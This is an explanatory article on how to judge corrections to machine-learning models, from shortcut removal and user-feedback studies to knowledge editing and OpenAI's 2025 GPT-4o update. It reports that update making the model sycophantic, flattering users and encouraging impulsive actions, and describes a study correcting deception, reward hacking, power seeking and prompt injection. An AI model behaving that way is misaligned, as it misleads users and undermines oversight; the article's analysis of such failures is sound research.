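All of these tests require a list of shortcuts. On the ISIC19 skin-lesion images, Friedrich and colleagues marked only the coloured patches. After they penalised the network's attention to the patches, some explanations highlighted the dark corners of the photographs instead. The network may have used the corners all along, or the explanations may be wrong. Brightening the corners and comparing how the predictions of the corrected and uncorrected networks change would help to show whether the corrected network uses the corners and whether the uncorrected one already did.

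An experimental recruiting tool at Amazon raised the same difficulty. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool had marked down applications containing the word "women's". Amazon edited it to treat particular terms neutrally, but this could not guarantee that it wouldn't discriminate in other ways. Reuters did not say whether anyone had measured if it did.

Researchers disagree about how well even known shortcuts are understood. *MiMu* (2025), which introduces a method for reducing several shortcuts together, describes the effects of their interactions as unknown. Its discussion suggests that a weak shortcut can make a model rely less on a strong one. Alavi's additive rule has no such interaction because each shortcut keeps its own weight.

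### Cases that used to be right

A negative flip is a case that the model got right before the correction and gets wrong after it. A positive flip is the reverse. The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between them:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{\text{positive flips} - \text{negative flips}}{\text{number of cases}}$$

An invented test on 1,000 cases shows how much this difference can hide:

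| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| **Wrong before** | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| **Total** | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, but the model now fails on 60 (7.5%) of the 800 cases it used to get right. Another correction could reach the same accuracy by fixing 40 cases and causing no new failures. Someone who had learned when to trust the old model would probably prefer the second correction.

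Comparing a group's accuracy before and after a correction gives only the minimum number of images that the model newly gets wrong. In the bird experiment, correcting the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark is misleading. The model must therefore have gone from right to wrong on at least 3.8% of those images, and the true share is higher if it went from wrong to right on others.

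Some negative flips would happen without any feedback. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks that differ only in their random seed give different answers on many images. The evaluator should therefore also retrain the model without the feedback and count the negative flips. If that retraining produces 45 and the correction produces 60, the correction may account for only about 15 of them.

Other flips result from removing a shortcut. In the invented cat and dog example, the correction did exactly what the person asked, but the corrected model still got 76 photographs wrong that the background-only model had got right. The background-only model had got those 76 right only because the background happened to match.

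When a case flips from right to wrong, the model may have lost a shortcut it relied on, or the correction may have had a side effect. To tell which, the evaluator can replace the shortcut in that case and run the *old* model on it. If the old model now gets it wrong, its earlier right answer depended on the shortcut. If it still gets it right, the correction has probably damaged something else. For example, Ghitu and colleagues argue that the input-gradient penalty works well only with a strong penalty on the network's parameters, which also hampers learning from the real evidence. The parameter penalty takes no account of which features are relevant, so it can weaken the model's use of the real evidence as well as the shortcut.

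### Local decisions

People may also cause side effects by judging each change on too few examples. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) asked 25 people with machine learning experience to improve a classifier of film reviews. Each person saw 56 words, one at a time, and decided whether the classifier should use each one. The screen showed examples of the word in use and the classifier's F1 score (a measure that combines two kinds of error) with and without it. The classifier trained on 400 reviews, and the displayed scores came from 100 others, the development set.

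The participants removed 28 words on average. The F1 score rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the development set but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 test reviews that they never saw. With only 100 development reviews, a few changed predictions are enough to move the score, so some of the choices probably suited only those reviews. However, in a statistical model of the participants' decisions, a word's emotional strength counted about three times as much as the displayed change in the score.

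Wu and colleagues report that the drop in score on the test reviews was not statistically significant ($p = 0.23$). This fits poorly with their summary figures, because an average change of −0.011 with a standard deviation of 0.019 across 25 people would normally be significant. Either way, the feedback did not improve the average classifier, and a developer who looked only at the development score would have thought that it did.

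The researchers then simulated such decisions in 97,200 runs, using three datasets, three learning algorithms and several rules for accepting a change. None of the rules had a reliable average effect. Feature selection tended to help slightly when there were 500 examples for training and development, and to do harm when there were 5,000. A person's knowledge of words seems to add little when the model can learn the same thing from the data.

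These results are less discouraging for corrections that target a shortcut. Wu and colleagues tested on reviews from the same source as the training reviews, and nobody had identified a shortcut for the participants to remove. In the newsgroup experiment, deleting words raised accuracy on web pages from a different source, but Wu and colleagues did not test on data from a different source. Their study is better evidence about many small adjustments made in response to a displayed score.

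A tool can show the wider effect of each decision alongside the example that prompted it. *Orbit* (2024), a system for designing ranking models with several goals, shows results for single examples and the whole dataset together. According to its description, this avoids the pitfall of focusing only on single examples. But people can still overfit to a whole-dataset score if they see it after every change.

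### Interference between people's corrections

When several people correct the same model, one person's correction can undo another's. Khani and Ribeiro call this interference and distinguish it from real disagreement, because the two need different remedies.

Suppose one person teaches a sentiment model that factual statements about religion are neutral, and another teaches it that insults aimed at religious groups are negative. Even if they agree on how to label every sentence, the second correction may make the model treat any mention of religion as negative. More examples near the boundary between the two concepts can fix this kind of interference, and Khani and Ribeiro offer a simple theory for estimating how many are needed.

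Suppose one person labels "The flight was ten minutes late" negative and another labels it neutral. No amount of data can make the model agree with both. Khani and Ribeiro's method can reveal such conflicts but does not resolve them, so somebody has to decide which label the model should learn.

An evaluator can detect whether a correction caused a new fault by keeping a set of tests from each person and running all of them after every correction. If a later correction makes an earlier person's tests fail, that person and the one who made the correction can both label the failed sentences without seeing each other's answers. Matching labels mean the model needs more examples, and different labels mean the people disagree.

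## How should real users' feedback and opinions enter the judgement?

In many experiments so far, the feedback came from a program that had been given the shortcut's location. When real people correct a model, the evaluator also has to find out whether their feedback is good enough to fix it and whether the improvement is worth their time. A separate question is whether people's belief that the model improved is evidence that it did.

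### Simulated and real feedback

An evaluator can repeat simulated feedback exactly, such as the generated masks for Decoy MNIST, or make it worse on purpose. If a method fails even with perfect masks, it is unlikely to work with masks from careful annotators. A method that works with perfect masks could still fail in practice, because real people have to notice the shortcut, understand the explanation and mark the right place.

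People also make different mistakes from simulated annotators. The incomplete masks that Friedrich and colleagues tested left out half of the correct region in every image, whereas a person may mark one image perfectly, misplace the mark on the next and skip the third. But a person may notice a shortcut that nobody planted, which a simulated annotator cannot do.

Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, measured how well people correct explanations and whether the order of the examples matters. An order effect occurs when the sequence of information changes a judgement. The correction loop could easily produce one, because a program usually decides what the person sees next. People might distrust the model for the rest of the session if they see many errors early, or stop checking if they see few.

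The researchers ran two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs, each containing one face, with a box that supposedly showed which part of the photograph the model had used. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face. There was no real model, so the researchers could decide when the box was wrong. In the first experiment, half of the wrong boxes overlapped the face by a quarter, and the other half missed it completely.

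In that experiment, 359 people each checked 40 images in a single session. Everyone saw the same images, and 60% of the model's boxes were right, but the errors came early for some participants, late for others and evenly spread for the rest. Feedback accuracy is the share of the true face region that the participant's box covered, and agreement is the share of the model's box that it covered.

| Correct boxes, first half → second half | Feedback accuracy | Agreement with wrong boxes, easy images | Agreement with wrong boxes, hard images |
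|---|---|---|---|
| 40% → 80% | 76% | 14% | 19% |
| 60% → 60% | 75% | 15% | 24% |
| 80% → 40% | 76% | 13% | 24% |

A person who put every box exactly on the face would have 12.5% agreement with the wrong boxes, because some of those boxes partly overlap the face. So the wrong boxes hardly influenced anyone on easy images. They had some influence on hard images, but less on people who saw most of the errors early. Pesenti and colleagues interpret this as a small effect of first impressions.

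The order in which participants saw the model's errors had little effect on the quality of their feedback. Participants were less accurate when the model's box was wrong, by 9 points in the group that saw most errors late and by 13 points in the group that saw them evenly spread. This difference was statistically significant, but the researchers say it may be noise.

The second experiment tested whether impressions carry over from one session to the next. In the first session, 354 new participants saw a model that was right on 40%, 60% or 80% of the images. The researchers then told them that the model had learned from everyone's feedback, and gave all three groups the same second session, in which 60% of the boxes were right. Feedback accuracy in that session was 78% in every group. Agreement with the model was 63%, 62% and 61%, with no significant difference. The researchers suggest that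 people may reset their expectations when they hear of an update. Within a session, a developer can reduce the remaining effect by shuffling the images.

Image difficulty affected feedback accuracy much more than image order did. In the first experiment, feedback accuracy was 88% on easy images and 62% on hard ones. A realistic simulation should therefore make the masks worse on hard images instead of adding the same error to every image.

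These figures describe the feedback, not its effect, because there was no model to retrain. The task was also easier than drawing a mask, because the box was already the right size. To find out whether such feedback is good enough, an evaluator could train one model on the masks people drew and another on perfect masks of the same images. If both reach the same accuracy on shortcut-free data, people's mistakes did not matter for that method.

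### Was the gain worth the time?

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, gave two groups the same amount of time to improve a real classifier. The 77 participants had little or no programming experience. The classifier sorted messages about hockey and baseball, and had learned from only ten labelled messages. There were also 1,185 unlabelled messages available.

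For 30 minutes, 37 of the participants could only label messages. The other 40 used EluciDebug, an email sorter that also let them add, remove and reweight words.

The EluciDebug group's classifiers reached an average F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the labelling group's. On average, the EluciDebug group labelled 47 messages and made 61 changes to words, while the other group labelled 182 messages. Each action in the EluciDebug group raised the F1 score by about 0.0034, roughly twice as much as an action in the labelling group.

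But dividing the 30 minutes by the number of actions gives about 17 seconds per action with EluciDebug and 10 seconds per label, so comparing gains per action exaggerates EluciDebug's advantage. The final scores are a fairer comparison because both groups had 30 minutes.

The result also depended on a restriction in the classifier. For the labelling group, it used only the ten most informative words, which a program reselected after each label. Kulesza and colleagues later recalculated the results using every word in the labelled messages and ignoring the changes people had made to words. The labelling group then scored 0.94 and the EluciDebug group 0.87. The best classifier in the study therefore came from half an hour of plain labelling and a full vocabulary. To judge whether richer feedback is worth the effort, an evaluator should compare it with the best classifier available from labels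 alone.

Labelling, however, requires enough examples. Kulesza and colleagues imagine an engineer who wants her email program to put a coworker's messages about hockey in a sports folder. By the time she has received enough of them to train the program, the hockey season may be over, although she could name the relevant words on the first day.

For images, the effort depends mainly on how many masks the method needs. In their main comparison on Decoy MNIST, Friedrich and colleagues used a mask for each of the 60,000 training images. At six seconds per mask, a person would need 100 hours. Ross and colleagues made a network switch rules with 50 masks, which would take five minutes at the same speed. Accuracy measured with a mask for every image is therefore a poor guide to what a person could achieve in an afternoon. It would help to repeat the correction with, say, 50, 500 and 5,000 masks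 and report the accuracy each time.

When errors mainly cost time, a developer can estimate how soon a correction pays off:

$$\text{days to break even} = \frac{\text{time spent on feedback}}{\text{errors avoided per day} \times \text{time lost per error}}$$

Suppose someone spends 30 minutes correcting an email sorter that handles 50 messages a day, and its accuracy rises by 20 percentage points. The sorter then misfiles ten fewer messages a day. If moving a message takes six seconds, the corrections save one minute a day, so it takes 30 days to recover the time spent making them. For a model that helps to diagnose skin lesions, the harm from a wrong answer would matter far more than the time.

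### Is a user's belief that the model improved evidence?

People who correct a model usually have an opinion about whether it got better. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, tested such opinions against a known change in accuracy. They showed 153 people three rounds of 30 photographs with boxes around human faces. Participants thought an AI system had drawn the boxes, but the researchers had prepared them by hand.

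One group corrected the boxes that were wrong, and the researchers told them the system would update itself with their corrections between rounds. The other group only said whether each result was right and expected no update. Within both groups, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest. Everyone saw 18 errors in total.

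Honeycutt and colleagues found that people who corrected a system trusted it less and gave lower estimates of its accuracy, whether or not it had improved. They suspect that correcting an error makes it more memorable. If so, surveying the people who corrected a model could make a successful correction look like a failure.

Participants' opinions still partly reflected the real change in accuracy. Those who saw accuracy rise reported more improvement than those who saw it stay the same, and those who saw it fall reported the least. But these were large changes, of 20 percentage points. A correction that affects only the few inputs where a shortcut causes errors would be much harder to notice.

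*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, a follow-up by the same researchers, reports three experiments in which accuracy stayed at 80% throughout, so any change people perceived was an illusion. The 107 people in the face experiment thought the system got worse. In the other two, 144 and 94 people checked a classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and they thought it got better. Even participants who gave no feedback and had no reason to expect an update thought it had improved. In the last experiment, participants also rated the words shown as explanations as more relevant in the third round than in the first, although the same classifier produced them all.

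The follow-up is weaker evidence that correcting a model lowers trust in it. In the face experiment, people who corrected boxes reported a greater decline than people who only judged them, but the two groups did not differ significantly in trust or in their estimates of accuracy. The abstract nevertheless reports that feedback lowered both. Half of the conditions reused data from the 2020 study, so the follow-up is not an independent replication. Telling people that the system was learning from them made no significant difference.

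The researchers suggest that people lose confidence when they correct plain mistakes and gain it when the feedback is partly a matter of opinion, such as which five words matter most. They acknowledge that the experiments cannot establish this, because the face and text tasks also differed in other ways. For example, the system's answers were explained only in the text task.

People may even expect improvement before the model has done anything new. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments with 180 people each, one using a classifier with about 76% accuracy and the other using one with about 95%. Participants reviewed 20 of the classifier's predictions about whether an email was about hockey or baseball. Some saw the three most influential words in each email, and some could correct the prediction or suggest better words.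 Everyone then rated how well the model would do on another set of emails.

Participants generally expected the model to improve, including those who had given no feedback. Those who had given detailed feedback expected more improvement, which was reasonable because the researchers had told them that the model would use their feedback. The model never used it. Someone who expects a model to improve may see improvement in whatever it does next.

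Giving feedback increased trust with the less accurate classifier, whereas Honeycutt and colleagues found that it lowered trust. An evaluator therefore cannot fix users' ratings by adding or subtracting a standard amount. A sham update would give a better baseline: the evaluator tells all users that the model has changed, but gives half of them the old model and explains this afterwards. If satisfaction on a seven-point scale rises by 0.6 points with the corrected model and by 0.5 with the old one, the correction itself accounts for only about 0.1 points.

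Explanations can also change how people feel about a model without changing the model. With the weaker classifier in the study by Smith-Renner and colleagues, 73% of people who saw explanations but could not give feedback said that using the model would frustrate them, compared with 50% of people who had neither explanations nor a way to give feedback. If a developer adds explanations or a feedback button along with a correction, a change in satisfaction may have nothing to do with the correction.

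### Knowing the task and knowing the model

Some users know the task better than the evaluator does, so it may seem wrong to discount their opinions. A dermatologist can recognise a wrong diagnosis, and for a personal email sorter the user's wishes define the right answer, because only the user can say where a message belongs.

But someone can know the right answer to every case and still misjudge how often the model gives it. In the follow-up's face experiment, 107 of 111 people passed a check that required them to recognise at least 75% of the system's right results and at least 75% of its wrong ones. Yet when the system's accuracy was constant, those 107 believed, on average, that it was falling. The evaluator should therefore ask users about single cases and calculate the overall accuracy from their answers.

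Users also judge a model only by the cases they see, and those cases, like an ordinary test set, may not reveal that the model relies on a shortcut. The evaluator has to supply cases in which the shortcut is missing or misleading.

Trust is still worth measuring, because people may refuse to use a model that works. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a case in which train operators switched off automatic alarms they distrusted, and accidents increased. A developer would need to know whether users distrust a corrected model, but would have to treat that separately from whether the correction worked.

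### Questions that users can answer well

Asking users to predict the corrected model's answers is informative. After the 30-minute task, Kulesza and colleagues gave participants three messages about swimming and tennis that a classifier had supposedly learned from. They then asked which topic the classifier would choose for each of 12 new messages, and why. They graded only the reasons, because participants could easily guess the right topic from two options. The EluciDebug group averaged 15.8 points out of 24, and the labelling group 10.4.

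Most of the difference came from words with no obvious connection to their topic, where the EluciDebug group scored 6.8 out of 8 and the other group 2.8. However, the EluciDebug group could see a display of the classifier's important words during this test, so their score reflects how well they could read the display as well as what they had learned by using the program. Both groups did badly on questions about the classifier's preference for the larger folder, averaging 1.8 and 0.6 points out of 8. People who understood the classifier better tended to produce better classifiers, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

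An evaluator who judges a correction by asking users to predict the model's answers should choose inputs on which the shortcut and the real evidence point to different answers. On ordinary inputs, someone who knows nothing about a 90% accurate model can predict its answers 90% of the time by always giving the right answer. Suppose a user believes that a skin-lesion model no longer relies on coloured patches. The evaluator adds a patch to ten malignant lesions that the model classifies correctly without one. The user predicts "malignant" for all ten, but the model classifies seven as benign, which shows that the user's belief was wrong. Good predictions alone would not prove that the correction worked, since a user can also correctly predict that a model will fail.

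Users can also choose between the old and new models without knowing which is which. The evaluator runs both on the same inputs and shows users the cases where the answers differ, with the two answers in random order. The evaluator should leave out the explanations, because users could vote for a worse answer if its explanation is more plausible. Some of these users should be people who did not give the feedback, since those who did may recognise the answers they asked for.

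Suppose the two models disagree on 60 of 200 messages, and users prefer the new model's answer on 42 and the old model's on 18. If users had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in 1,000. With two possible folders, one of the models must be right whenever they disagree. If the users chose correctly, the new model is right on 24 more messages than the old one, a gain of 12 percentage points. The 18 messages where users preferred the old model's answer are then negative flips, which the evaluator can examine for side effects. The result is evidence about the shortcut only if some of the 200 messages are ones where the shortcut leads to the wrong folder.

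Finally, users can search for remaining faults. The evaluator gives each person either the old or the corrected model, without saying which, and counts the different faults they find in an hour. If people find an average of 12 with the old model and 3 with the corrected one, the correction has probably helped in the areas they searched. A low count is weak evidence if the searchers would have missed the faults anyway, so some of them should receive a model with a known fault. Searchers also need to change the inputs, because attribution maps alone can leave people undecided about a faulty model, as Adebayo and colleagues found. A person who can paste the same dog onto a new background may discover in a few tries that the model relies on the background.

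## How is a correction to a large language model judged?

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it answers questions on almost any subject. Someone may want to correct a single fact or a general habit, such as flattering the user. In both cases, nobody can list in advance every answer that should change and every answer that should stay the same.

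### Correcting one fact

Knowledge editing changes what a model answers about a particular fact without retraining the whole model. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that researchers usually test. Reliability means the model gives the corrected answer, and generalisation means it also does so when the question is rephrased. Locality means unrelated answers stay the same. Portability means the model can use the new fact in further reasoning.

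Suppose a model gives Leeds as the location of the Halden Museum, an invented museum that has moved to York. A developer edits the model so that it answers "York".

| Criterion | Test question | Before the edit | Right answer after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | In which city is the Halden Museum? | Leeds | York |
| Generalisation | Where do I have to go to visit the Halden Museum? | Leeds | York |
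| Locality | In which city is the Royal Armouries Museum? | Leeds | Leeds |
| Portability | Which river flows through the Halden Museum's city? | Aire | Ouse |

A model that has only memorised the wording of the edit passes the reliability and locality tests but fails the other two. A model that now places every museum in York fails only the locality test, and only if the test question is close to the edit. A question about the boiling point of water would not reveal the error.

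An evaluator should report the share of edits that pass all four criteria as well as the average for each, because that share cannot be worked out from the averages. If 95% of edits pass on reliability, 80% on generalisation, 90% on locality and 50% on portability, the share that pass all four could be anywhere from 15% to 50%.

### Scoring with part of the answer supplied

Editing methods had scored close to 100% on reliability in earlier tests. Yang and colleagues attributed much of this success to how the tests were scored. The tests used teacher forcing, in which the scorer gives the model the correct previous tokens at each step, even if the model would have written different ones.

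For example, the right answer to "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Suppose an edited model would answer "Albert Einstein", and each word is one token. Under teacher forcing, the scorer replaces "Albert" with "Wilhelm" before the model predicts the next word. The model may then predict "Conrad" and "Röntgen". It would score 67% for getting two of three words right, even though its own answer would have been wrong.

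The earlier tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hid anything the model wrote afterwards. To measure these effects, Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets. They edited models on questions the models had got wrong, one edit at a time, and then let the models write freely. Another language model judged the answers.

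Six editing methods had an average success rate of 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta, compared with about 96% under the older scoring. The average over three models also fell on two older benchmarks, from 95.6% to 43.8% on one and from 96.5% to 55.7% on the other, so the new questions were not the main reason for the drop.

A further experiment with Llama-3-8b and 3,000 of the questions shows which changes made the success disappear. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it and adds one more. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning. ROME and MEMIT rewrite the parameters that seem to store the fact, and GRACE and WISE add separate memory modules. The figures are reliability in percent.

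| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older scoring | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 100.0 | 96.7 | 92.9 | 99.6 | 76.5 |
| A judge decides whether the answer is right | 100.0 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 99.2 | 70.0 |
| The model decides where to stop | 20.2 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 30.1 | 4.6 |
| The question comes with instructions | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

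Most of the fall in success comes when the model has to stop by itself. Some edited models kept repeating the answer, and others added something false, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The low figures therefore combine two faults, failing to give the corrected fact and failing to stop after the answer. A user might forgive a repeated name but not a false addition. Instructions helped four of the five methods, probably because they make a model more likely to stop. GRACE's success, however, fell to zero because its edits hardly carry over to differently worded prompts.

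Removing teacher forcing lowered the average by four points when the test question matched the edit exactly, and by 19 points when the question came with instructions. A test that reuses the wording of the edit can therefore understate how much teacher forcing inflates scores.

Some newer studies score corrections differently. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same objection and lets the models generate freely. Its automatic judge agreed with people on 96% of 250 answers. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports results with and without teacher forcing, so they can be compared with older work.

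### A thousand edits in a row

A model in use would need many corrections, and each edit changes the model that the next one starts from. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits in sequence and then tested all of them. Reliability averaged 9.3% across all methods and three models. The paper's text gives this as the average without FT-M, but its table gives 9.3% only with FT-M included. FT-M reached 40.5%, and the other methods averaged about 3%.

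FT-M's result overstates how well it worked, because it kept some of the edits but changed most of the unrelated answers, with locality averaging about 9%. GRACE had perfect locality, but only about 2% of its edits worked. A method that changes nothing would also score 100% on locality, so a high score means little unless the edits also work.

In another test, Yang and colleagues applied MEMIT to 100 facts in five batches of 20 and retested the earlier batches after each new one. Later edits disrupted the first batch, and its success rate fell sharply. An evaluator who tested each edit only immediately after making it would have missed this. *FisherEdit* (October 2026) uses the stricter procedure of testing every edit on the final model, and it also checks abilities such as writing code.

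The result also depends on which model is edited. *ALOE* (2026) tested older methods on sequences of up to 1,301 edits. On two Llama models, ROME, MEMIT and a third method, MEND, lost almost all their edits on one benchmark. On the newer Qwen3-8B, the edits survived, but ROME's locality was 0.20 or lower. The paper's own method kept at least 95% of its edits and 98% of unrelated answers in every test. Researchers who did not design the method still need to confirm those results.

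### Ripple effects

Portability is hard to test because one fact can have many consequences. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark for testing it, called RippleEdits. The benchmark includes 2,000 recent facts and 2,000 false ones made by swapping in wrong answers. One example gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

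| Criterion | What the edited model should answer |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe |
| Composition with facts about the new answer | Carminowe's profession is among the professions of Prince's siblings |
| Composition with facts about another subject | Carminowe is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince |
| Subject aliasing | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson, which is Prince's full name |
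| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

The researchers tested only edits that had succeeded, and only questions for which the model could already produce the underlying facts. Even so, MEND, ROME and MEMIT averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts. Almost all the edits carried over to other names for the subject, but far fewer carried over to logical consequences. ROME on GPT-2 averaged 26.5% on logical generalisation.

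Excluding failed edits separates whether an edit took hold from whether its consequences followed, but it also makes the overall result look better. If 40% of edits take hold and the model gets half of their consequences right, the score is 50%, even though the model gets only 20% of the consequences of all the edits right through successful edits.

Cohen and colleagues found that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the model. They put a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before the question, without changing the model's parameters. On the set of random false facts, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model averaged 82.5% with this method and 48.7% with ROME, which edits the parameters. Any claim that an edit was worthwhile should therefore include this comparison. However, the sentence has to be in every relevant prompt, so this method needs a way to find the right sentence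 for each question.

After edits made with the ROME method, LLaMA failed some questions about the edits' consequences. In a sample of 200 such failures, the model gave the old answer in 20.5%, declined to answer in 45%, and wrote something wrong or irrelevant in 34.5%. An evaluator who checked only whether the old answer had gone would count most of these failures as successes.

The correct consequences of an edit are not always clear. If a footballer changes teams, his league may change, but whether he moves to another country depends on facts that the edit does not contain. RippleEdits avoids some of these unclear cases by using hand-written rules for 54 relations and going no more than two steps from the edited fact, so it cannot detect damage further away. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) extends the approach with logical rules and still finds a large gap between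 performance on the edited fact and on the facts connected to it.

### A loss that the four criteria miss

A model can pass the usual tests and still lose an ability that nobody tested. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from*, bad, looked at how models decide between their own memory and a document. Each test gives the model a question and a passage that supports a different answer from the one it remembers. Anand then computes

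$$\text{preference for memory} = \ln \frac{P(\text{remembered answer})}{P(\text{answer in the passage})}$$

A positive value means the model relies more on its memory than on the passage, and a negative value means the opposite. The values should differ between facts, because a model should rely on its memory more for some subjects than for others.

After 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a cautious form of fine-tuning, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was unchanged to four decimal places. But the spread of these values on unedited facts fell by 36%. The model had become less able to tell when it should believe the passage.

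The error rate also rose from 21.7% to 34.2% in the quarter of decisions where the model was most confident, and Anand estimates that overall accuracy understates the harm about threefold. As a control, Anand made a random change to the parameters that was the same size and gave the same MMLU score. A measure of how well confidence predicts errors worsened by 0.107 after editing and by 0.005 after the random change, so the size of the change alone does not explain the loss. The result comes from a single-author preprint and needs replication, but it shows why an evaluator should test what people use the model for, such as answering from documents, as well as the facts near the edit.

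### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings from users can change a model's general behaviour. OpenAI added such ratings when it updated GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included newer data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

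Before the release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence:

- Offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared test sets, generally looked good, including those of its behaviour.
- In A/B tests, which compare versions among real users, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. Some were more concerned about its changed tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

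None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. It trusted the good numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen that the behaviour was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday, it began to restore the previous version.

The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they seemed. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to please people would do well on such a test, and any measure becomes less reliable once a model is trained to score well on it. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback". A person can like an answer that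 encourages a bad decision, then regret the decision a week later.

The testers' remarks came from a different source and pointed to the real problem. But they were vague, which gave developers little to act on, and the testers might have disliked a harmless change of style. A sycophancy test could have settled whether the problem was real. For example, the evaluator could describe the same quarrel twice, once from each person's point of view, and count how often the model sides with whoever is asking.

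OpenAI has not shown how much each change contributed. It says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift and that the other changes "may" have played a part. To find out, it would have to retrain the model with each change left out in turn.

After the rollback, OpenAI said that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a release, even if the A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was an indirect measure or a tester's judgement. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional early test phase for some releases.

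### Correcting ten kinds of behaviour

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) shows how to guard against misleading scores when evaluating such corrections. In the study, AI agents built with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that correct unwanted behaviour in small open models. People chose the failures and the tests but did not rate individual answers.

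The ten failures were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into answering a harmful request, and a prompt injection is an instruction hidden in data the model processes. Reward hacking means exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

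For each failure, the agents tried to improve the score on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions. The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves, combined over the $B$ benchmarks as a geometric mean:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}, \qquad \text{overall} = \Big(\prod_{b=1}^{B} \text{closed}(b)\Big)^{1/B}$$

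Suppose a model starts at 60% on three benchmarks and ends at 90%, 80% and 62%. It has closed 75%, 50% and 5% of the gaps to 100%. The ordinary average of these is 43%, but the geometric mean is 27%. If the last benchmark had stayed at 60%, the geometric mean would be zero, so a method can't score well by improving only the easiest benchmark. Chen and colleagues also found that training against a single benchmark did not improve results on others.

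A held-out benchmark, which the agents never saw, tested each failure in new circumstances. For prompt injection, the test changed from text tasks to an agent that uses tools. For power seeking, it used different games from the same benchmark, which are easier to generalise to. The top-scoring method beat the uncorrected model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures.

The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, so those scores were no longer an independent test. For an independent test, they used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke the unwanted behaviour and a judge scores the worst response. The chosen methods did better than no correction on almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the original size.

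### What the capability check allowed

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability. They measured this with 300 questions from MMLU, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts from IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. A method failed if its 95% confidence interval on any of these lay entirely below the original model's.

This rule detects only large losses. For a model that scores about 75% on 200 prompts, the interval extends six points in each direction, so it can lose ten points and still pass. IFEval scores fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the failures. Any one of these drops could be due to chance. But if rises and falls were equally likely and the ten results were independent, all ten scores would fall about once in 1,000 times. The tests shared prompts and some target models, so they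 were not fully independent, but a real loss is still the more likely explanation.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, another version of the paper, describes the methods as "preserving general capability", and according to Anthropic's summary they did not degrade it. The version with the narrower title uses the phrase "largely preserving", which fits the IFEval results better. Counting negative flips would have been a more sensitive check, because the models answered the same prompts before and after the correction.

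### The comparison with human researchers

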